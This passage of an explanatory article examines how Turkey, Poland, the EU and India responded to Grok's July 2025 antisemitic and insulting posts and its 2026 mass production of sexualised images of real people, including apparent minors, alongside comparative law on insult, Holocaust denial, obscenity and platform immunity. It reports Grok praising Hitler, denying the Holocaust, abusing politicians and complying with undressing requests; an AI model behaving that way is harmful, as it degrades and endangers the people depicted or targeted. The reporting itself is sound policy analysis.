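# How governments outside the United States respond to offensive and unlawful output from American chatbots

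## How an American chatbot comes to break another country's law

A chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language, and many chatbots also draw or alter pictures. Several of the most widely used come from American companies, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, and Grok, which Elon Musk's xAI developed and which also works inside the social network X. People use these programs in most of the world, and the software is largely the same everywhere, but laws differ much more between countries. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, and denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany and France, while the US Constitution protects most speech of both kinds. A company can therefore break a foreign law through its chatbot without anyone there deciding to.

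Some output that breaks another country's law is also illegal in the United States. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford interviewed in *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (Hendrix, 2026), points out that turning a picture of a real, identifiable child into sexual abuse material has been a US federal crime for 30 years. Whether or not the output is legal in the United States, governments abroad have responded with orders to remove posts, blocks on whole services and formal investigations. Most of these cases concern Grok, and most stem from two episodes: its antisemitic, pro-Hitler and insulting posts of July 2025, and the sexualised pictures of real people it made at users' request around the new year of 2026.

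### What sets a chatbot's behaviour

Nobody writes a chatbot's answers in advance. They come out of several layers of work, some slow to change and some very quick.

The slowest way a chatbot comes to produce unlawful output is through its training data. A developer runs an enormous amount of text through a language model, the mathematical system at the core of a chatbot, and the model learns to predict how a text continues. If that text contains slurs, conspiracy theories or pornography, the model can then reproduce them. xAI used public posts from X to train its model, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into whether using European users' posts was lawful.

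The developer then trains the model further on preferred answers. Human raters, or other AI models standing in for them, compare several answers to the same request, and the training shifts the model towards the kind they rate higher. This stage shapes much of a chatbot's manner, including how readily it refuses, how blunt it is, and how far it goes along with a user who keeps pushing. Both kinds of training adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. An engineer can't remove an unwanted behaviour by deleting a line from the weights, so the company has to train the model again and test the result. A small correction may take days, and a new model may take many months.

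The system prompt is much easier to change. It is a set of standing instructions in plain language that the operator's software places before every conversation. An operator can rewrite it in minutes, and the new version shapes the next answer. The software can also attach other material. When someone asks Grok something in a reply to a post on X, the model receives that post along with the request.

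Filters are programs that run outside the model. One checks the user's request and can stop it before it reaches the model; another checks the finished text or picture and can withhold it. An operator can tighten an existing filter or switch off a feature within hours, but building a filter for a new kind of content takes longer.

*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, similarly separates "moderating behavior" through training from "moderating content" through live filtering. AI Forensics also accepts that no combination of measures will remove every harmful output, because the same request does not always produce the same answer. If a government wants a change by tomorrow, the company can alter the prompt or the filters, or switch the system off, without changing the trained model.

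### The July 2025 posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated antisemitic tropes in replies to users on X. The next day, a court in Ankara blocked access to about 50 other Grok posts that Turkish authorities had identified as insults to the president, the founder of the republic and religious values, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok*.

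xAI published its explanation on 12 July. In the company's statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes, the trouble began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when an update changed code upstream of the Grok account. The update brought back a set of instructions that xAI had already retired, and these altered the way the bot interpreted users' posts. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* adds the company's description of the effect: Grok now drew on the posts around it even when they "contained extremist views". In practice, a user would call on Grok in an extremist thread, the software would pass the thread to the model, and the reply would echo it in public.

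xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July. The faulty code ran for 16 hours, which puts its end at about 3 p.m. Pacific time that day, and the company then disabled the account. People could still talk to Grok privately. xAI removed the retired code, reworked the system around it and published the new system prompt. The Grok account also announced that xAI was taking down posts and had acted to ban hate speech. None of these repairs required a new model, and xAI insisted that the fault was independent of the language model underneath.

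That account comes only from xAI and is probably incomplete. Musk gave a somewhat different explanation at the time, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Compliance comes largely from training on preferred answers, so his explanation implies that the model was also part of the cause. Both explanations can be true. Instructions that tie replies more closely to the surrounding posts lead to praise for Hitler only if the model can write it and its training has not made it refuse.

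The timing raises a further doubt. On 4 July, after complaining that Grok's answers were too liberal, Musk announced that it had been significantly improved. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by the office of US Senator John Hickenlooper, asks whether tests before that release had shown any sign of antisemitism. It also recalls that Grok engaged in Holocaust denial after an update on 14 May 2025. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised to prevent anyone from changing the prompts without review, but retired instructions went live again less than eight weeks later.

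By xAI's account, the July 2025 posts were an alignment failure in the narrow sense, meaning that an AI system behaved in a way its developer did not intend. In a broader sense, the term also covers behaviour that departs from what the people it affects can reasonably demand, whatever the developer intended. The undressing images fit that sense better. AI Forensics argues that the system "worked as intended", because users could get the pictures simply by asking.

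### The undressing images

xAI had been loosening its limits on sexual content for months. In August 2025 it introduced a "Spicy Mode" on Grok's website, which allowed adult content up to full nudity. That autumn, according to a report in The Atlantic that Hendrix cites, an update to the system prompt lifted restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. On X, meanwhile, more and more users were asking Grok to undress the people in other users' photographs, and on 29 December, as The Independent reported, X presented its users with a feature for altering real photos.

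A user could have Grok alter a photograph by posting a single reply that tagged Grok and gave an instruction such as "put her in a bikini". The Grok account then posted the altered image as a public reply, where the person in the picture and her followers could see it. For *Grok Unleashed*, a study for AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95 per cent were replies, and 97.5 per cent of those were to someone else's post. These shares cover every kind of request, including ordinary questions; at least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image.

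Reuters journalists counted 102 attempts in ten minutes to get Grok to put people into bikinis. Grok complied with about one in five, but there were so many requests that the refusals made little difference.

On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the feature rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between that day and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation. The reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to identify sexual images, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 per cent of the output, or 1.8 million images, most likely showed women in a sexualised way.

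The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that researches online abuse, used a wider definition and reached a higher figure. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly on X over the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January (some reports give 9 January as the end date). With the help of an AI tool, it classified 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, which scales up to an estimated 3,002,712 of all the images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces these results.

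With a sample this size, chance could move the total by only about 1 per cent either way, and the definition of a sexualized image matters far more. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the Center counted a picture if it was photorealistic and showed a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids. The Center did not look at the requests behind the pictures. Its 3 million therefore includes pictures of people who do not exist and, presumably, of users who wanted to see themselves in a bikini, as Musk did. The number of real people whom Grok undressed against their will is unknown. Bouchaud's separate sample of 20,000 images, mostly from before the rush, does support the general proportion. In that sample, 53 per cent of the images showed people in minimal attire, and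 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women.

### What the figure of 23,000 children means

The most repeated number from the Center's study is about 23,000 sexualised images of children. This is an estimate of 23,338, scaled up from 101 pictures in the sample labelled "Likely Children". With so few cases, the margin of error is wide, from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The figure is based on apparent age. A news report carried by LexisNexis quotes the Center as describing images "that appear to depict children", and "sexualised" is used as broadly as in the rest of the study, so it includes swimwear. The figure does not count images that meet any country's legal definition of child sexual abuse material, a distinction that later articles blurred. Engadget had written that Grok created "a sexualized image of children" every 41 seconds. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images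 in eleven days*, using the same numbers, said that Grok had created child sexual abuse material at that rate.

Many of the pictures were disturbing by any standard. The Center found that a user had turned a child's before-school selfie into a bikini picture, which was still on X on 15 January. Bouchaud manually reviewed the 2 per cent of images that seemed to show people aged 18 or under and found 30 of young or very young women and girls in minimal attire. Those 30 were 0.15 per cent of the sample, compared with the Center's 0.5 per cent, but Bouchaud's category was narrower and the sample came from an earlier period.

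The Internet Watch Foundation is the British body that classifies child sexual abuse material for law enforcement. On 8 January its *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reported sexualised and topless images of girls aged 11 to 13, which users of a dark web forum claimed to have made with Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator. The foundation's analysts considered these to be abuse material under UK law. Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk's Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that they had found nothing so clearly illegal from the Grok chatbot on X. The finding covers only what the analysts had seen by that date, and other countries draw the legal line elsewhere. Still, the best evidence of plainly criminal images concerned Grok Imagine rather than the chatbot on X, whose output everyone was counting.

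### Two ways to reach Grok, and the companies behind them

Grok is both an embedded and a standalone chatbot. An embedded chatbot works inside another service, as Grok does when it replies to posts on X. A standalone chatbot has its own website or app, and only the user sees the answer. Grok's replies on X are public by default, so they spread immediately and outsiders can count them. The standalone Grok's output stays private unless a user shares it, although AI Forensics notes that "share" functions can make private conversations searchable. The estimates above exclude what people made in private on Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics found far more explicit material than on X.

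xAI can apply different restrictions to Grok's public account on X and to its private chats. In July 2025 it froze the account while private chats continued, and the limits X placed on image requests in January 2026 did not extend to the Grok app or website.

Legal responsibility is split as well. X's terms of service cover Grok on X, while SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) cover the standalone product and expressly exclude Grok on X. X itself operates through two companies. Under X's developer terms, developers based in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the EFTA states (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) contract with X Internet Unlimited Company in Dublin, and all others contract with X Corp. in Texas. The Dublin company was called Twitter International until April 2025.

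Standalone Grok has no such European counterpart. xAI's *Europe Privacy Policy Addendum* named the American company X.AI LLC as the controller of European users' data, the company that decides how the data is used and is legally responsible for it. The terms of 27 October 2026 name SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, a Nevada company with its main office in Austin, Texas. An authority that wants to act on Grok therefore has to choose which company to pursue. In February 2026 Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), opened investigations into both the Dublin company and X.AI LLC, while the Irish Data Protection Commission (2026) opened one into only the Dublin company.

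All of these companies belong to one group, and the xAI of 2025 is the same business as the SpaceXSI of December 2026. xAI bought X Corp. in March 2025, before either of the two main episodes. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then bought xAI in February 2026 (O'Brien, 2026). According to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, the business took the name SpaceXAI in July, and Musk announced in October that it would become SpaceXSI after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence" in place of AI.

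### Main episodes involving Grok

- 14 May 2025: xAI updates Grok, which then engages in Holocaust denial.
- 7–8 July 2025: A faulty update leads to antisemitic and pro-Hitler posts on X, until xAI disables the account after 16 hours.
- 9 July 2025: A court in Ankara blocks access to some 50 of Grok's posts.
- August 2025: xAI introduces "Spicy Mode" on Grok's website.
- 29 December 2025: X offers its users a feature for altering real photographs.
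- 31 December 2025 to 8 January 2026: Grok posts more than 4.4 million images on X.
- 8–9 January 2026: X limits image requests to Grok's account to paying subscribers.
- 10–16 January 2026: Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines block Grok.
- 12 January 2026: Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opens an investigation into X.
- 14 January 2026: X announces that Grok's account will no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing.

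## Offensive, unlawful and unsafe output: three different complaints

Critics of Grok's posts and pictures made three different complaints, often in the same breath:

- The output offends. People who see it, or whom it describes, find it insulting, degrading or contrary to their values.
- The output is illegal where someone reads it. Making or publishing it breaks a particular law of that country, whether or not anybody minds.
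- The system lacks safeguards. The company left out precautions, such as tests, filters or a study of the risks, that would have prevented the output or made it much rarer.

Officials rarely separate complaints that output is offensive, unlawful or unsafe. In November 2025, after Grok posted in French about the gas chambers at Auschwitz, a European Commission spokesman called its output "appalling" and contrary to Europe's values. He added that X had to address the risks relating to Grok, as Foo reported in *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok* (2025). He was complaining about offence and safeguards, and both complaints would apply whether or not the posts broke any country's law on speech.

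Output can offend without being illegal or exposing a missing safeguard. When Google's Gemini drew Black and Asian Nazis in 2024, Musk called its output "insane", and Google switched the feature off until it could fix the problem. *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* (DiResta and Szóka, 2026) calls the pictures "silly, but not remotely illegal". If anything, Google had over-corrected by tuning Gemini to show a range of people without excluding requests where that made no sense.

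An inoffensive sentence can also be unlawful. In 2025 Campact, a German political association, took xAI to the Regional Court in Hamburg because Grok's account on X had falsely stated that the association received government money. Hardly anyone would call that an insult, and a filter for slurs or nudity would not have caught it. But Campact argued, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*, that the statement infringed its personality rights, which in German law include protection of reputation.

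A safeguard can also be missing before anything has gone wrong. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that X had produced three annual reports on the risks of its service, as the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires, and that none of them mentioned Grok.

### One reply in four countries

Suppose a user on X asks a chatbot built into the site what it thinks of Turkey. The chatbot replies publicly that the Turkish president is a rat and that the Holocaust never happened, and ends with a sexual swearword. People in the United States, Turkey, Germany and India all read the post.

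An American lawyer would start from the First Amendment, which presumptively protects all speech, and look for an exception. Defamation requires a false statement of fact, and nobody would take "rat" as one. Holocaust denial is not an exception. A swearword is not legally obscene either, because obscenity covers only material that appeals to a prurient interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and has no serious value. The reply is therefore lawful. X may still delete it, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. It is not quite certain that a chatbot's words count as speech (a federal judge in Florida declined to assume so in May 2025), but that matters little here, since no American statute forbids the reply.

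In Turkey, calling the president a "rat" is enough to make a chatbot's output unlawful. The laws behind the July 2025 order against Grok's posts, which also protect the memory of Atatürk, carry up to four years in prison, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values*. Critics say the authorities often use the law to stifle dissent, while the government says it protects the dignity of the office. Turkey has no specific ban on Holocaust denial, so a chatbot's denial of the Holocaust, which would concern a German prosecutor most, may well have no legal consequence there.

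German law has almost the opposite priorities. It punishes anyone who publicly denies the Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the public peace, with up to five years in prison. The same denial by a chatbot in a standalone chat, where one user reads it, would probably fall outside the offence because it isn't public. Parliament abolished Germany's special crime of insulting foreign heads of state with effect from 2018, after the comedian Jan Böhmermann had been investigated over a vulgar poem about Turkey's president. Ordinary insult is still a crime, but it is normally prosecuted only if the insulted person files a complaint. France has banned Holocaust denial since 1990, with a maximum sentence of one year and no requirement that the denial could disturb the public peace.

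In India, the swearword would attract the most attention. Under the Information Technology Act, publishing obscene material electronically carries up to three years in prison for a first offence. Material is obscene if it is lascivious, appeals to prurient interest or tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely audience. In March 2024 the Supreme Court quashed a case against the makers of a web series full of coarse language and held that vulgarity alone is not obscenity. The reply would probably not count as obscene under that ruling, although Indian officials did take up Grok's abusive answers in Hindi. A sexual picture would be riskier, but the same court ruled in 2014 that even nudity is not automatically obscene.

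So a filter that removed only the sentence about the Holocaust would deal with the main German problem but not the Turkish one. Both countries wrote these offences for human speakers, however, so a court that finds a chatbot's words illegal must still find someone to hold responsible for them.

### What American law forbids

American law is stricter about intimate images of real people. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to knowingly publish such images of identifiable adults without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid report, and the Federal Trade Commission can seek heavy penalties from those that don't.

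The act would have done little about the undressing images. It covers nudity and sexual conduct, and many of Grok's pictures showed underwear or swimwear. *Ten Ways Policymakers Should Respond to the Grok Bikini Fiasco*, from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, acknowledges that such "bikini photos" can cause serious harm without meeting the federal threshold. It suggests using harassment and cyberstalking laws instead, which target the user who requested the image. DiResta and Szóka add that the removal duty covers only the reported image and identical copies, so a user could upload the same photograph again and have Grok make a new version.

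Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is an obstacle for a victim who wants to sue the company, because it gives internet services broad immunity for what third parties post. The immunity does not cover federal crimes or unlawful content that a service itself develops, even "in part". DiResta and Szóka think that Grok develops such content when it generates an image that undresses someone. ITIF argues that a service should be liable for images that its chatbot both generates and posts, but not for those that a user makes with a tool and then decides to share. On that view, the company could be liable for images from the embedded Grok, but mostly not for those from the standalone version.

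The company's best reply is that the user supplied both the photograph and the instruction. In a 2008 case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, a federal appeals court held that a service loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. When a user types "put her in a bikini", it is arguable whether the user or the service made that contribution. The company's argument is much weaker for text, because a person who asks a neutral question and gets a libel back has contributed nothing unlawful. The Supreme Court could have defined the limits of Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, but it decided the case without doing so.

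### Why child abuse imagery is illegal almost everywhere

Laws on insult and obscenity protect an official's dignity, public order or an audience's sensibilities, and countries value these things differently. Laws against child sexual abuse material protect the child in the picture, who is harmed whatever the local public thinks of nudity or free speech. A United Nations protocol of 2000 requires its members to criminalize producing and distributing such material, and more than 170 countries have joined, including the United States.

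Consent isn't an issue either, because a child can't give it. A company often can't tell from a picture of an adult whether she agreed to it, so it has to rely on reports. DiResta and Szóka point out that when the picture shows a child, the company can usually compare it with a database of known material or assess the image itself. This makes it easier to demand that companies filter such images.

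The agreement does not fully extend to computer-generated sexual images of children who do not exist. Britain forbids them, but the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on them in 2002 because no real child was involved. American prosecutors can still use obscenity law against them. Several federal appeals courts have since held that the First Amendment does not protect images made by altering photographs of real children, the kind Grok's users were asking for.

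The legality of sexualised images of children in swimwear is harder to judge. ITIF notes that abuse material need not show nudity, since American courts also consider factors such as pose and setting, and concludes that Grok's sexualised images of children could be illegal. DiResta and Szóka think that Grok's bikini pictures of a 14-year-old actress probably aren't. Vergnolle describes all of the roughly 23,000 images in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate as child sexual abuse material, and calls this a case in which illegality is "least in doubt". That description fits the images that the Internet Watch Foundation's analysts examined, but not the whole estimate, which includes swimwear images.

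Strict laws can also hinder safeguards. A company that tests its model's defences by trying to make it produce abuse imagery risks committing the crime it wants to prevent. DiResta and Szóka therefore support a proposal by Pfefferkorn and other Stanford scholars to give good-faith testers immunity.

### Malfunction or intended product

Output can be offensive, unlawful or unsafe whether or not the developer intended it. An "alignment failure" in the narrow sense is output the developer did not intend, and only one of the two Grok episodes fits that definition.

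Musk blamed a technical glitch for the July 2025 posts, according to The National (2025). The European Conservative's *EU Commission Wants To Have a Word with Musk Over 'Antisemitic' AI* calls them a "half-day malfunction" that politicians then used to push for censorship. xAI quickly disabled the account and apologised, which fits the view that the praise for Hitler was a malfunction.

The dates don't fit so well. Over the weekend before the faulty update of Monday 7 July, Grok was already spreading conspiracy theories about Jewish control of the media, according to Stieffatre, in *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*. That same weekend xAI had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", an instruction that The Verge reported and PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model* quotes. The company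 wanted an irreverent chatbot, and at least some of the offensive posts came from that decision. (Grok also told a Polish fact-checker that Musk's update had made it "more 'based' and right-wing". This is weak evidence, because a chatbot has no reliable knowledge of how its developer changed it.)

The case for intention is stronger for the undressing images. An xAI employee advertised in 2025 that the image tool could "do nudity", according to Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). Vergnolle argues that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built", and cites internal documents according to which its safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Users could get bikini pictures without any hacking, although Musk spoke of "adversarial hacking" and of fixing bugs. xAI first responded by restricting the feature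 to paying customers, whereas Google had switched Gemini's off.

X's own rules complicate this, because they prohibit sexual images of people who have not consented and declare "zero tolerance" for the sexual exploitation of children, including in AI-generated media. By those rules, Grok's pictures departed from what the company intended, but the product itself suggests that many of them did not. A company's conduct after it learns of a problem is probably a better guide to its intentions, and xAI tolerated bikini pictures of adults for about two weeks. It did suspend some users over images of children, so those images look more like a failure in the narrow sense as well.

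One reason to call both episodes alignment failures is that a developer's wishes are a poor standard for people who never agreed to them. A woman whose photograph Grok has altered can reasonably demand that the system refuse such requests, whether an engineer made a mistake or followed a plan. If only unintended behaviour counted, a company could avoid failures by setting fewer limits on what it intends its system to do.

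On the other hand, calling an answer "misaligned" can make a business decision sound like a technical accident, and send people looking for a research solution when the company could have switched the feature off. It also hides disagreement about what people can reasonably demand. Staff of the US House Judiciary Committee (2025) describe the DSA as "a censorship tool", while European officials see it as protecting fundamental rights. DiResta and Szóka observe that "censorship" mixes up three claims: that someone suppressed speech, that doing so broke American law, and that it was wrong. The word "misaligned" can blur fact and judgement in the same way.

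The broader sense works well for abuse imagery and for images that digitally undress strangers, because few people who saw such output would defend it. It is much less useful for rude remarks about politicians, because remarks that people in one country welcome as blunt may be illegal in another.

### Poland's complaint

On 8 July 2025, in replies to Polish users, Grok called Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, "a fucking traitor" who had sold the country to Germany and the EU. The post had more than 880,000 views before it disappeared, according to Notes from Poland, an English-language news site. When a user asked for a gangster-film version of a 1980s crisis in Tusk's marriage, Grok's reply abused both Tusk and his wife. Grok also insulted Tusk's opponents, calling the former prime minister Mateusz Morawiecki a "smartass in a suit" and writing offensive posts about the opposition leader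 Jarosław Kaczyński.

The next day Krzysztof Gawkowski, the minister for digital affairs, complained of "a new level of hate speech" and warned that Poland could ban X. He also wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, to ask for an investigation under the DSA. In the letter, which Stieffatre quotes, he argued that the harm had come about "by design". He said on the radio that freedom of speech "belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence", as Amwal Al Ghad's *Poland* reported. That distinction leaves out the human user who wanted a gangster story and the people who chose Grok's instructions.

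Whether the posts were illegal depends on Polish law. The DSA leaves the definition of illegal content to national law and, exceptionally, other EU laws, as *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen* (2026), a reply to a parliamentary question, explains. Insult and defamation are crimes in Poland, including online, but a minister's letter to Brussels can't replace a charge, which the insulted person has to bring himself, according to a guide by the Polish ombudsman, Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich.

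Insulting the president is a separate offence in Poland and leads to public prosecution. It does not protect the prime minister, and courts can be lenient even when the target is the president. In September 2022 the Court of Appeal in Warsaw ruled in the case of a man who had insulted the president. The case ended without a conviction because the insult did negligible social harm. The legal commentary *Sprawa J.Z. w związku ze znieważeniem Prezydenta RP* criticises the ruling for neglecting the president's dignity.

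Much of what Grok wrote about Tusk repeated common Polish political attacks in coarser language. The opposition Law and Justice party regularly accuses him of serving German interests. Grok's sexual insults to Tusk's wife, who holds no public office, would probably have made a stronger criminal case than anything it wrote about treason.

The Commission did not have to settle these questions. Its spokesman replied that X was obliged to assess the risks it posed, "including Grok", as Kroet reported in *EU Commission talking to X about Grok’s antisemitic comments* (2025). This turned a complaint about insults into one about safeguards, which can succeed even if no individual post was illegal.

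The Commission moved slowly. It called xAI's representatives to a technical meeting in mid-July, according to Kolodny's *Musk's xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok's 'horrific' antisemitic posts*. On 19 September it sent X a request for information that included questions about the antisemitic posts, as it later disclosed in a press release that IT-Online reprinted. It opened a formal investigation only on 26 January 2026, after the undressing images. In PAP's *Global big techs not exempt from EU digital laws, says Polish minister*, Gawkowski said it did so at Poland's request. Poland may have helped to put Grok on the agenda, but the press release mentions neither Poland's letter nor insults to politicians. The summary in the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns illegal content such as manipulated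 sexual images, gender-based violence and harm to people's wellbeing.

The case was still undecided on 3 December 2026. According to IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*, a Commission official told members of the European Parliament that X's challenge is about whether the Commission used the right procedure, not whether Grok produced illegal content.

In January 2026 Polish President Karol Nawrocki vetoed a bill that would have implemented the DSA and let officials order platforms to remove illegal content, which he called "administrative censorship". The government prepared two new bills, but in August the Commission was still complaining that Poland had not fully implemented the act, according to Papiernik's *Mamy poważny problem z Polską* (2026).

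## Who is responsible for the output: India and the threat to platform immunity

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) can write to X directly, whereas a Polish minister who wanted action against Grok had to write to Brussels. In January 2026 MeitY warned X that if it failed to control Grok, it could lose the legal immunity that platforms have for their users' posts. The threat depends on Grok's output counting as somebody else's speech, which is far from clear.

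### What safe harbour protects

Safe harbour is immunity for intermediaries, the services that carry or host what others say. In *India May Scrap Safe Harbour for Social Media Platforms*, Raj uses YouTube to explain why it exists. Users upload millions of videos a day, and Google could not reasonably check each one before publication and answer for it in court.

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act of 2000 gives platforms immunity only for "third party" information. To keep that immunity, a platform generally must not start a transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify what it contains. It must also exercise due diligence, which mostly means following the IT Rules, regulations that the government issued in 2021 and can amend without passing a new law.

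A platform loses the immunity if it helps or induces someone to commit an unlawful act, or if it leaves unlawful content up after learning of it from a court order or government notice (Business Standard, *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms*, 2026). It also loses the immunity if it breaks the IT Rules. The Supreme Court decided in 2015 that a private complaint is generally not enough to give a platform knowledge of unlawful content, so that platforms would not have to judge for themselves which posts are legal.

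Losing immunity removes a defence but does not itself penalise the company. A prosecutor still has to prove that the company broke some other law, such as the ban on publishing obscene material. MeitY can assert in a letter that a platform has broken the conditions for immunity, but the letter doesn't take the immunity away. A court has to decide whether the assertion is true when someone brings a case.

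The threat can work long before that. In July 2021 the government told the Delhi High Court that Twitter (now X) had lost its immunity because it had not appointed the local officers that the IT Rules require. Twitter appointed them within weeks, and the government then told the court that the company was complying.

The most important of these officers is the chief compliance officer. Every social network with more than 5 million registered users in India must appoint a senior employee who lives there to this job. The officer can be personally liable for users' content if the company neglects its due diligence, but only after a hearing. Indian courts can therefore act against the officer even though the engineers who can change Grok work in the United States.

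### Removal notices and blocking orders

Indian officials who want a post to disappear can use Section 79 or Section 69A of the same act, as Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) describes. The powers differ in almost every respect:

| | Removal notice under Section 79 | Blocking order under Section 69A |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Any unlawful act, including obscenity and defamation | Sovereignty, defence, state security, foreign relations, public order, or incitement to related crimes |
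| Who decides | Authorised central or state officials, including senior police | The central government |
| Safeguards | Written reasons and a monthly review by a senior official | A committee examines the request and normally hears the platform |
| If the platform refuses | It loses its immunity for that content | Up to seven years in prison |

Obscenity is not a ground for a blocking order. Unless officials can present Grok's sexual pictures as a danger to public order, they have to rely on Section 79. In theory a platform may ignore a removal notice and defend the content in court, but few companies would take that risk for a user's post.

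### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

If a user insults a politician on X, the user is the third party and X is the intermediary. There may be no third party when Grok writes the insult, because the model composes the sentence, the software posts it under Grok's name, and the business that built the model also owns the network. If Section 79 protects only other people's information, X never had immunity for Grok's replies.

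The definition of an intermediary supports this argument. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* summarises it as someone who receives, stores or sends material "on behalf of another person", and the act applies this test separately to each electronic record. X can therefore be an intermediary for a photograph that a woman posts but not for Grok's altered version of it. The act also attributes a message sent by an automatic system to the person for whom the system was programmed. Parliament wrote that rule with electronic contracts in mind, but it also fits chatbots fairly well.

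X could argue, as it might under Section 230 in the United States, that the user is the third party. That argument is weaker under the Indian wording, because a platform that "modifies" information fails one of the conditions for immunity, and altering a photograph is a clear case of modification.

X could also argue that xAI, Grok's developer, is the third party. xAI and X Corp. have been separate legal persons throughout, and The Wire described Grok as a separate firm that merely "maintains an account" on the network. But X offers Grok to its users under its own terms of service, and both companies belong to one group, so a court might well refuse to treat xAI as a third party.

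The companies have a better argument in the act's express listing of search engines as intermediaries, although their software also selects and arranges material without any human decision. So automation alone can't disqualify a service. But a search engine points to pages that other people wrote, while a chatbot can produce a libel that exists nowhere else.

MeitY has its own reason not to argue that immunity never applied, because its IT Rules bind only intermediaries. If xAI or Google is not an intermediary for its chatbot's answers, the company is more exposed in court, but the ministry can't demand due diligence for those answers or set a 72-hour deadline. The police would have to prove an ordinary crime instead. This is probably why Indian officials still treat chatbot companies as intermediaries, even when the chatbot plainly wrote the words itself.

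### Gemini's answer about Modi

In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that critics had accused Modi of pursuing policies that some experts call fascist, but its answers about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky were more evasive. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for information technology, said that the answer about Modi violated the IT Rules and several provisions of criminal law. Google said that it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini was not always reliable on current events.

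Gemini is a standalone chatbot, so only Google and the user took part in the exchange. Chandrasekhar still invoked the rules for intermediaries. It is also hard to see which law the answer broke, since it reported an opinion that some people hold.

On 1 March MeitY sent platforms an advisory, a letter setting out how it expected them to apply the rules. It required companies to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users, and to report back within 15 days. Start-ups protested. Chandrasekhar said on social media that the demand applied only to large platforms, which the advisory had not made clear. On 15 March MeitY replaced it with a version that no longer required permission, but companies still had to warn users that such models could be wrong.

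The ministry had no statutory power to license AI models. The advisory's force came from the suggestion that a company that ignored it was neglecting its due diligence and might lose its immunity. MeitY continued to issue advisories, and that November a written answer in the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, listed advisories on AI among the ministry's measures. In August 2026 an official said that the ministry might introduce a rule requiring intermediaries to follow its advisories or risk legal action, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

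### Grok's Hindi abuse

In mid-March 2025 an Indian user asked Grok on X to name the ten accounts he had most in common with. When Grok did not answer, he added a Hindi insult, and Grok replied with the list and an insult of its own. Other users found this funny and began provoking Grok, which swore back at some of them and gave blunt opinions on Indian politicians.

MeitY contacted X, but officials said they had sent no formal notice to X or xAI. They were still trying to work out who would be liable for such a reply.

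The user, xAI and X had all contributed to the output. The user had set the tone, and a model that imitates the language around it will often swear at someone who swears first. xAI had trained Grok to be irreverent and written its system prompt. X had built Grok into its service and made its replies public. But the user had not written Grok's words, xAI did not control what people would ask, and X could point out that another company's model had produced the replies.

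The last excuse was stronger in mid-March than it was later, because xAI bought X at the end of that month. It's also doubtful that the replies broke any law, given the Supreme Court's view that vulgar language alone is not obscene. If they didn't, nobody needed immunity, and the officials' restraint was sensible.

### The notice of January 2026

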